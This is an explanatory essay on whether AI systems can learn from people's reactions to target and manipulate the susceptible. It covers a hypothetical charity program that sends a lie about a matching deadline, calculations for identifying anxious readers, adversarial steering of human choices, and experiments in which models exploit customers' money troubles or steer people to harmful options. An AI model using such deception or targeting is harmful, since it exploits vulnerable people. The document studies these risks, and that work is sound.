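Suppose, for illustration, that the midnight email raises the chance of a gift by 2 percentage points among susceptible readers and lowers it by 0.1 points among the rest. Sending it then increases expected gifts from any reader with more than about a 5% chance of being susceptible. Because readers who don't believe the offer mostly ignore it, the program could send the lie to large numbers of people on weak evidence that they are susceptible.

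### How much data it takes to find a difference

The program also has to discover who is susceptible, which usually takes much more data than discovering that an email works. Suppose it sends two emails to *N* people, half of them getting each, and that individual outcomes have variance σ². The variance of the estimated difference between the emails is

σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*.

To find out whether the difference is larger for older readers than for younger ones, the program has to compare four averages, each based on a quarter of the readers if the age groups are equal in size. The variance of that comparison is

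4 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*.

The number of people required is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the difference being detected. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as the email's average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that large takes 16 times as many.

Detecting a one-point advantage overall (6% against 5%) took about 16,300 readers. If the advantage is 1.5 points for older readers and 0.5 for younger ones, the program needs about 65,000 readers to detect that one-point difference between the groups. If the advantages are 1.25 and 0.75 points, it needs about 261,000, which is more than the charity's whole list. The program also has to find out which traits matter, and if it tests 20 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will seem to matter.

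Detecting a difference in an appeal's effect between two groups takes more people when the groups are unequal in size. If *q* is the share of people in the smaller group, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)] times as many people as detecting the average effect. That is 4 times as many when the groups are equal and 51 times as many when the smaller group is 2% of people.

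None of this stopped the therapy chatbot, probably because its users differed so much. In the approval example, deception raises the approval rate among vulnerable users from 40% to 90%. By the earlier sample-size formula, about ten such users per type of reply would be enough to detect that increase, and a service with 1,000 users would have them. So how easily a system can learn to target people depends heavily on how much real people differ.

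### Models that already use a customer's troubles

A language model can learn these differences from its training text, which contains many examples of people selling things to the worried and the poor. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They first asked each model which option it recommended, then gave it the role of a company's assistant and the goal of getting the customer to take the other option.

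In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

Each message to the assistants mentioned either a difficulty, such as being short of money, or its opposite. Jiang, Li and colleagues measured how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the company's option. They defined targeting as

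The measure is the change in the rate when the goal is added, for customers with the difficulty, minus the same change for the other customers.

To use invented figures, if the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for customers with plenty, the targeting effect would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes any general increase in pushiness, much as the definition of susceptibility removes a general willingness to give.

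Across the nine open models, the effect was 6.7 points for customers who mentioned anxiety and 10.4 for those who were short of money. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted anxiety or lack of money. Among the newest models, the latest Gemini showed effects of 19.4 and 21.6 points, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the company's option.

The models used the customer's situation as an argument 3.4 points less often with customers who said they didn't understand the product than with those who said they did. The models may still have misled these customers, because an assistant can mislead someone who knows little without mentioning how little she knows.

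These assistants got their goal from an instruction, not from people's reactions, so the experiment doesn't show that the result from Williams and colleagues holds for newer models. It does suggest that a newer system would start with guesses about which arguments suit which people, and so might need less data than the calculation above implies. Jiang, Li and colleagues did not test whether anyone followed the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether those guesses are right.

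### Predicting reactions from personality and beliefs

Braca and Dondio (2023), in *Persuasive communication systems*, tried to predict people's reactions from their profiles. They surveyed 1,022 people about their personality, background and 35 beliefs that can indicate where someone is emotionally vulnerable, such as a need for approval. Participants then read statements about the benefits of higher education that used techniques such as flattery, rhetorical questions or appeals to authority, and rated how much each statement influenced them. Machine-learning models predicted these ratings with 53% to 70% accuracy. Reactions to flattery and rhetorical devices were the easiest to predict, and adding the questions about beliefs improved the results.

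This is modest evidence that profiles contain useful information. The ratings measure how influenced people felt, which may differ from how influenced they were. Someone who gives everything a high rating would also seem susceptible to every technique, so the models may partly have learned who rates generously. A better test would be whether the models can predict how much more one technique changes a person's mind than another.

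Braca and Dondio point out that long questionnaires are impractical for most companies. A system might instead infer similar traits from behaviour. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports links between people's personalities and the language of the texts they read, and proposes using these links in a browser extension that warns people about political ads aimed at their personality. An advertiser could use the same links to choose which ads to show each person.

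### Ads matched to personality

In the best-known field study of this idea, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues inferred personality from people's digital footprints and showed them Facebook ads written to suit it. They concluded that an appeal changes people's behavior more when it matches their psychological characteristics. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, a later review, notes that the experiments involved more than 3.5 million people but covered only two traits, extraversion and openness to experience. It also notes that Matz and colleagues did not claim that everyone can be targeted successfully.

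Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that the design could not support a firm causal conclusion because advertising platforms choose which users see each ad, the same problem Braun and Schwartz described for A/B tests. Showing two ads to both extraverts and introverts removes some of the bias. If one ad is better, or one group clicks more on everything, that advantage cancels out when researchers compare matched ads with mismatched ones. But Facebook's software might pick keener customers among extraverts for the extraverts' ad than for the other ad. The matched ad would then get more clicks even if its wording had no special effect on extraverts.

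In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but considered it highly unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. The study remains good evidence that personality targeting can be profitable for an advertiser on Facebook, but weaker evidence that matching the wording to personality is the reason.

### Political messages written for one reader

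In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) avoided the delivery problem by controlling which message each participant received. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to narrow groups or individuals. Participants reported characteristics such as age, gender, education and political affiliation, and GPT-4 then wrote a message on a political issue. Some participants received a message tailored to their real characteristics, some received one tailored to the wrong characteristics, and others received the best message GPT-4 could write without personal data. The table gives the average rise in support, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

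| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Untailored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The average difference between the correctly tailored and untailored messages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.226). That *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points in favour of the untailored messages to 0.9 in favour of the tailored ones, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Each additional characteristic given to GPT-4 raised support by only an estimated 0.13 points, which chance could easily explain. People aged 46 or over did respond more to tailored messages than younger people did, but Hackenburg and Margetts also checked several other characteristics,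 which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance.

They suggest three possible reasons for the result. The strongest arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may lack information about what particular groups believe. Or it may have information only about a group's typical view, and so write in stereotypes that put off the many members who don't share that view.

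In the NATO results, correct tailoring beat wrong tailoring by 4.66 points, which suggests that people did respond differently to different messages. But correct tailoring did 2.75 points worse than no tailoring. An experiment that compared only matched and mismatched messages would have counted this as a success for targeting. A charity deciding whether to tailor its emails needs to compare tailored emails with its best general email, because it can always send that one to everyone.

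Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for detailed psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with the first point but rejected the second, because characteristics such as party affiliation and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the information available to campaigns. They pointed out that their study measured changes in attitude directly in a randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

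### Newer trials of personalised messages

The newer evidence is also mixed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies that support tailoring political ads to personality with generative AI. The same three researchers also worked on *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), which found in three further studies that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of tailored ads. Carrella and colleagues call the benefits of microtargeting well established. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two studies on controversial US issues that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

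The much larger study of political conversations by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personalisation mattered less than training models for persuasion or giving them better prompts. Training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive.

An experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) is often cited on the other side. When GPT-4 had demographic information about the person it was debating, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than a human debater's. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time. Because the comparison was with humans, the 81.2% combines the effect of the personal data with any difference between GPT-4 and a human, although *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. According to Jiang,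 Li and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 without the data was about as persuasive as people. This suggests that the data helped, but the summary doesn't give the size of the gain.

The form of the message may explain part of the disagreement. A debater can use personal information to choose its next argument and then see how the opponent replies, while the writer of a 200-word message gets one attempt. Researchers also measure different things. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of conversations about charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect whether they donated. A system that learned from people's opinions of its messages could therefore get better at writing messages that people feel suit them without becoming more persuasive.

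The research on language models is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly personalised the messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperform people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation, so a charity could benefit without knowing anything about its readers.

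Most of these trials tested whether tailoring makes ordinary arguments more persuasive, so they provide little evidence about who believes a lie. A good argument about NATO may appeal to many kinds of people, but a false claim fails with anyone who knows it is false. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which the effects of deceptive arguments written by language models varied with people's existing views, their knowledge of the topic and how much they cared about it. People could therefore differ more in their susceptibility to deceptive appeals than to honest ones, and knowledge may predict those differences better than personality does. The charity's list probably doesn't record what anyone knows about matching gifts, but if a reader writes back to ask how they work, the program could infer that this reader may know little about them.

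## Following a person's emotions and beliefs during a conversation

A reader who writes to the charity may sound anxious in her first message and relieved by her third. Her age and personality haven't changed, so a profile based on them wouldn't capture the difference. A system that is messaging with her can revise its estimate of her mood after each reply and choose its next message accordingly.

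### Estimating a hidden state

Her anxiety is a hidden state, meaning one that the system never observes directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of the people who write in are anxious. An anxious person has a 60% chance of asking whether she has missed the deadline, and anyone else has a 20% chance. Out of 100 people, 18 would be anxious and ask, and 14 would ask without being anxious. When a reader asks, the probability that she is anxious therefore rises from 30% to

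(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

Moods also change between messages. If 20% of anxious people calm down before their next reply and 10% of calm people become anxious, the estimated chance that the person is anxious falls to 49%. A second worried reply, again three times as likely from an anxious person as from a calm one, would raise it to 75%. This calculation treats the two replies as independent evidence, so the program would overestimate the chance that someone is anxious if she writes in a worried tone whatever her mood.

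The program can then choose a message. Suppose the message with the midnight deadline draws gifts from 10% of anxious readers and 2% of calm ones, while a plain message draws gifts from 5% of both. The deadline message draws more gifts on average when the probability that the reader is anxious exceeds 37.5%. The program would send the plain message at the original probability of 30%. After one worried reply, it would send the deadline message, with an expected 6.5% chance of a gift.

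The program can even do better by asking a question before making any appeal. If 32% of readers give a worried answer, it can use the deadline only with them, and the overall chance of a gift rises from 5% to about 5.5%. Real replies are probably less informative than this, because people and models read emotion poorly from text and voice. If anxious people were only one and a half times as likely as others to sound worried (30% against 20%), a worried reply would raise the estimated chance that a reader is anxious from 30% to just 39%.

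A system can also do this without a category for anxiety or an explicit probability. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. Training adjusts how the network updates this list so that it predicts the next step better. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, trained such networks to predict people's next choices in a simple game. About two-thirds of the 101 players had unipolar or bipolar depression, but the networks did not need a theory of how either condition affects choice.

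### Steering people in three games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, went from predicting choices to influencing them. They fitted a recurrent network, the learner model, to records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the learner model towards a chosen behaviour, because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games. They then tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three games, the learner model was fed each person's moves and updated its summary of that person, which the adversary used to select what the person would see next.

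In the choice game, people repeatedly picked one of two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. The adversary was meant to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it set which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square per game, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. The learner model came from the records of 484 people. The 157 people who then played against the adversary picked the target 70% of the time.

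The adversary mostly placed the target square's rewards where the person was likely to find them and the other square's rewards where she was likely to miss them. Every face correctly showed whether that choice had earned a reward, but the rewards people saw made two equal squares look unequal. True stories about plane crashes can mislead in the same way. However, Dezfouli and colleagues recorded people's choices but not their beliefs, so the game is evidence that the adversary steered people and only suggests that it deceived them.

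In the response-inhibition game, people had to press the space bar at a common signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing at a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 signals, a tenth of which were rare. The learner model was built from the data of 770 people. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare signals late in the game, when people were more likely to make errors. It received no information about the person playing, so this result shows that a system can exploit a weakness common to most people without tracking anyone.

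In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalise the players' earnings. The first began with generous repayments to win trust, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than random repayments did. The second played 155 people, and the gap between its earnings and theirs was significantly smaller than with random repayments.

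These games show the mechanism clearly because the researchers controlled everything the adversary could do. Because of the quota of 25 rewards, the results can't be explained by people simply preferring the better square. The adversary had no list of human weaknesses. It found its tactics using only a network fitted to ordinary play, and they worked on people who had not supplied the data.

The games are very different from an emotional conversation. In the choice game, the adversary had only four options before each choice (reward both squares, neither, or either one), whereas a chatbot can write almost anything. Each choice also produced an unambiguous record within seconds. The network that followed people's choices had only ten units, according to the paper's supplement, and it probably followed their expectations after recent wins and losses. Some players may have felt frustrated or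 betrayed, particularly in the trust game, but nobody measured this. In an announcement by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where two of the three researchers worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical, though he thought its implications could be "quite staggering".

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial steering in the choice and response-inhibition games using even smaller networks, with four units each. They report that people's behaviour before any steering predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had shown almost no preference at the start. This supports the premise that a system can use people's behaviour to identify whom it could steer. But when researchers measure susceptibility as a change from a starting point, some correlation of this kind appears automatically, because people who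 start low have further to rise.

### Tracing beliefs from turn to turn

Most studies of persuasion measure people's beliefs only before and after a conversation, which doesn't show when those beliefs changed. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked human participants about their beliefs after every message. In the basic design, a participant rated her agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued against her initial leaning for four turns. Participants moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side than people who had discussed an unrelated topic.

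People's beliefs followed two broad patterns. One group of 44 people ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. Another group of 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly moved back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would have missed the early peak. If donors follow the same pattern, a charity that always asked for money at the end of a conversation would often ask after their beliefs had peaked.

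The evidence on emotional appeals was mixed. People in the group whose beliefs changed a lot had received messages with more emotional content, but a separate analysis of 32 people found no clear relation between emotional content and belief change. Appeals to authority were associated with less change, both among these 32 people and in 750 debates from an earlier study. Moore, Goodman and colleagues consider these findings exploratory. They also warn that repeatedly asking someone for her opinion can affect the answers. A charity could hardly ask donors for a rating after every message, so it would have to infer their beliefs from their replies.

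The same researchers built a simulated listener that stores its beliefs about each topic as a small network of related claims. For example, if the listener believes that short videos reduce attention spans, it is more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each one affects. A formula then adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, giving more weight to logic, authority or emotion depending on the listener. Finally, a language model writes the reply.

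An AI judge rated these simulated conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real ones and about 64 for those in which an ordinary language model played the listener. But the new listener was hardly better than ordinary language models at reproducing how real people's beliefs changed, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new listener also leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity, so it follows beliefs much more closely than feelings.

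### Rewarding each turn

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used estimates of belief to train a persuader, Qwen3-4B. Language models supplied all the reactions. The listener was the larger Qwen3-14B, with a hidden profile that explained why it would resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop.

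After each reply, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and added three yes-or-no questions to it. The questions asked the listener whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it had become more open to the proposal. Instead of letting the listener answer freely, they read the probabilities that it gave to "yes" and "no". The persuader never received the questions or the answers. The belief score after turn *t*, *B*ₜ, is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions, so it runs from −1 to 1. The reward for the turn is

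*r*ₜ = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2.

In an invented example, the score rises from −0.6 to 0.2 and then falls to 0. The persuader receives 0.4 for the first turn and −0.1 for the second. The total, 0.3, depends only on the first and last scores, so the persuader can't earn more by upsetting the listener and then winning it back. During training, each turn also receives credit for changes in belief on later turns, which makes training less likely to undervalue a friendly opening that affects belief only later.

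The persuader also received a reward for the final decision, from −3 for a rejection to +3 for full acceptance, and another model scored its strategy. With all these rewards, it won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. That fell to 35.8% without the belief reward, and to 19.2% with the belief reward alone, because the persuader made the listener more receptive without securing a commitment. Doubling the weight on belief change also cut acceptance, to 30% at best. Rewarding a system too heavily for the estimated feeling can therefore make it worse at getting what its owner wants.

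The trained persuader asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages and later moved on to practical plans and requests for a decision. Liu and colleagues say that it learned this structure without explicit instruction. However, their prompt for every persuader included the advice "Diagnose first", and the model that scored strategy rewarded doing so, so training probably strengthened a pattern already in the prompt.

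None of the three questions concerned whether the persuader's claims were true, and Liu and colleagues did not measure false claims. The listener's instructions allowed concrete evidence to settle a concern, but the listener could not check the evidence, so an invented figure could earn the same reward as a real one. The same was true of the simulated juror in the Old Bailey experiment. Nobody can directly observe the probabilities in a real donor's mind, so a company that wanted to train on people would need a separate program to estimate their beliefs from what they write. Training could then reward messages that exploit that program's mistakes.

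### Whether the system needs a model of emotion

After training, Liu and colleagues' persuader had only the text of the conversation to work with, so if it followed the listener's state, it did so implicitly. A model can also persuade people without following their state closely. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations behind.

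In their game, a persuader had to convince a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader had complete information, while the target lacked four of the nine relevant facts. Two particular facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but the full set would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader therefore had to withhold some facts to win, which makes the game a rare test of influence by omission.

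When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, o3 excelled if it was shown the bot's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance if it had to ask about them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 had information about the target's knowledge and values. Rhetoric could not help o3 persuade the bot, but Moore, Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric and other general methods, without planning around what a particular person thinks.

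o3 may still have had an internal representation of the people it talked to, but failed to ask the questions that would have filled it in. Researchers test for such representations with probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as the user's emotion, from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes could extract more information about the emotion in a user's message than the models gave when asked directly, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that a small number of dimensions captured much of how models represent emotion, and that these dimensions carried over to eight datasets in five languages.

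A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal numbers and see whether the output changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. To get a pattern for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion, averaged its internal activity over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

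The patterns also appeared when a user described a situation without naming a feeling. A message about unemployment and an eviction notice activated the pattern for "desperate" just before the model replied. The patterns also changed when the researchers varied the dose in a message about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous, keeping almost every other word the same. Strengthening or weakening the patterns changed the model's behaviour, including how often it flattered users. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

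The patterns reflect whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, someone the user mentions or the assistant, so they aren't a running record of the user's mood. But a language model can draw on its internal activity from earlier in the conversation, and Sofroniew and colleagues argue that it can effectively follow a person's emotional state this way. A recurrent network, by contrast, has to carry everything forward in its summary.

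Models also represent other things about users. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained programs to identify a model's assumptions about a user from its internal activity. The programs identified these assumptions better than asking the model directly did, and predicted how the model's behaviour would change when the researchers edited them. Choi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces her unfounded fears.

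A system trained on donations or approval could therefore start with useful information about emotions and users, and training would only have to link that information to the appeals that work. Something similar must have happened when Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to recognise exploitable users. No one has yet tested whether a model trained to persuade relies specifically on its representation of emotion. Researchers could check by suppressing that representation and measuring whether the model becomes less persuasive.

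### Learning the simulated listener's quirks

Much of this research trains systems on simulated listeners, and such a system may learn only what works on the simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this by swapping two adversaries' opponents. They had trained one adversary against the network fitted to people and the other against a network fitted to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. In simulation, each adversary got the network it had trained against to pick the target about 75% of the time. After the swap, the adversary trained for people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against the Q-learning network, and the other succeeded 58.1% of the time against the network fitted to people. Their advantages over chance shrank by about 80% and 66% respectively.

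The adversary trained for people lost much less of its effectiveness when it was tested on real people. They picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulation, so the adversary kept about three-quarters of its advantage over 50%. The network that simulated people had learned from hundreds of people playing the same game, which probably explains why its quirks had little effect.

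Language models that play an audience usually have no such grounding, and some of their quirks are extreme. Moore, Goodman and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the listener changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, one listener moved 89 points after bare denials and less than one point after real arguments. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with one ordinary listener, first with another and last with the listener that kept track of its beliefs. Training against either ordinary listener could easily have produced a persuader that repeats itself, which would fail with most people.

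Liu and colleagues' persuader transferred to listeners it had not trained on. It won full acceptance from 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% of those played by its training partner. These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because all the listeners followed the same written rules about when to accept and may share habits common to language models. Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people.

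Even a simulated listener fitted to data from real people can become unreliable during training, because the persuader reaches situations that the original data don't cover. If the charity has never told donors anything outrageous, a simulation built from its records can't reliably predict how they would react. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest trying the trained system on people, adding their reactions to the data, refitting the simulated person and repeating the process. They expect this would often converge on the desired behaviour. The charity's program would collect the data anyway, since every round of emails brings in new reactions from donors.

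## Whether it works on real people

Suppose the charity replaces its emails with a chatbot, trains it on donors' replies, and raises more money once the chatbot starts describing a matching donor who doesn't exist. That wouldn't be enough to confirm the fifth premise, that what a system learns from reactions holds for real people outside the laboratory. The chatbot might raise just as much without the story, and the story might come from its instructions or training text rather than from donors' reactions. There are three separate questions here: whether AI can persuade people, whether manipulation makes it more persuasive, and whether the system learned to manipulate from people's reactions. Most studies with human participants address only one or two of them.

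### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence that AI can persuade people is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the earlier study of political conversations, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

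The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in an online persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the positions that everyone argued for. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control conversation, and how much further the AI moved opinions than each group did.

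| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI had the advantage of writing much faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

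This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information rather than through any special skill with emotions. But the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims all at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Donors also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, but they rated it higher on every other tactic too, so the ratings may only reflect that it convinced them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not slow the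 AI down in this experiment. If they had, the canvassers might also have matched it.

None of this required the AI to deceive anyone, but the fact-checking results suggest that audiences can't be relied on to keep a persuader honest. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. A system trained on participants' suspicions or changes of opinion would therefore get little information about which of its claims were false.

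The models in these experiments followed instructions and did not learn from the participants. Only the debaters learned from people's reactions. Their coaching tool showed them how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person, what the AI would have written in their place, and how the researchers had prompted the AI. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Each debater had about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, while a company could train one model on the results of many thousands. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because the full set, labelled with each person's change of opinion, could be used to train persuasive models.

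### Whether manipulation adds to the effect

To find out whether manipulation helps, researchers have to compare an AI that manipulates with one that promotes the same thing without manipulating. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds, or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. They gave an initial opinion, had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and gave a final opinion. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

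Two groups of participants interacted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. With one group, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, and with the other, not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal. Some of the replies in that 8.8% may have contained nothing false.

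The extra manipulation had little consistent effect. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between how often a model uses manipulation and how often the manipulation works.

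They also found that people changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, for instance if Gemini appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Randomly assigning the tactics, as the charity could do with its deadline and its photograph, would show whether they caused the difference.

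The comparison with the cards is less informative. People can ask questions in a conversation, which they can't do with a card, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with manipulation. Also, no group talked to an AI that was open about which side it was on.

Lessons learned from one audience may not apply to another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions about policies and supplements, although the conversations strengthened those opinions less often. A system rewarded for changing what people do could therefore learn something different from one rewarded for changing what they believe, and what either learned might not hold in another country. Gemini also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real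 ones, so a simulated audience may not bring out the same behaviour as a real one.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on whether a list of proven techniques makes a model better at manipulation. In it, 233 people consulted GPT-4o about an imaginary purchase or emotional problem. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself. One version of GPT-4o was neutral and tried to help, a second had the hidden aim of steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological strategies. The table shows how many decisions shifted towards a harmful option, and how many people mentioned signs that the AI had a motive of its own.

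| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful shifts, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Harmful shifts, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Noticed a motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Noticed a motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral version.)

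The list gave no clear overall advantage. With it, participants' ratings of the options moved more for purchases but less for emotional problems. The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice when people were shopping, but each group had only about 40 people, so the gap between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six people.

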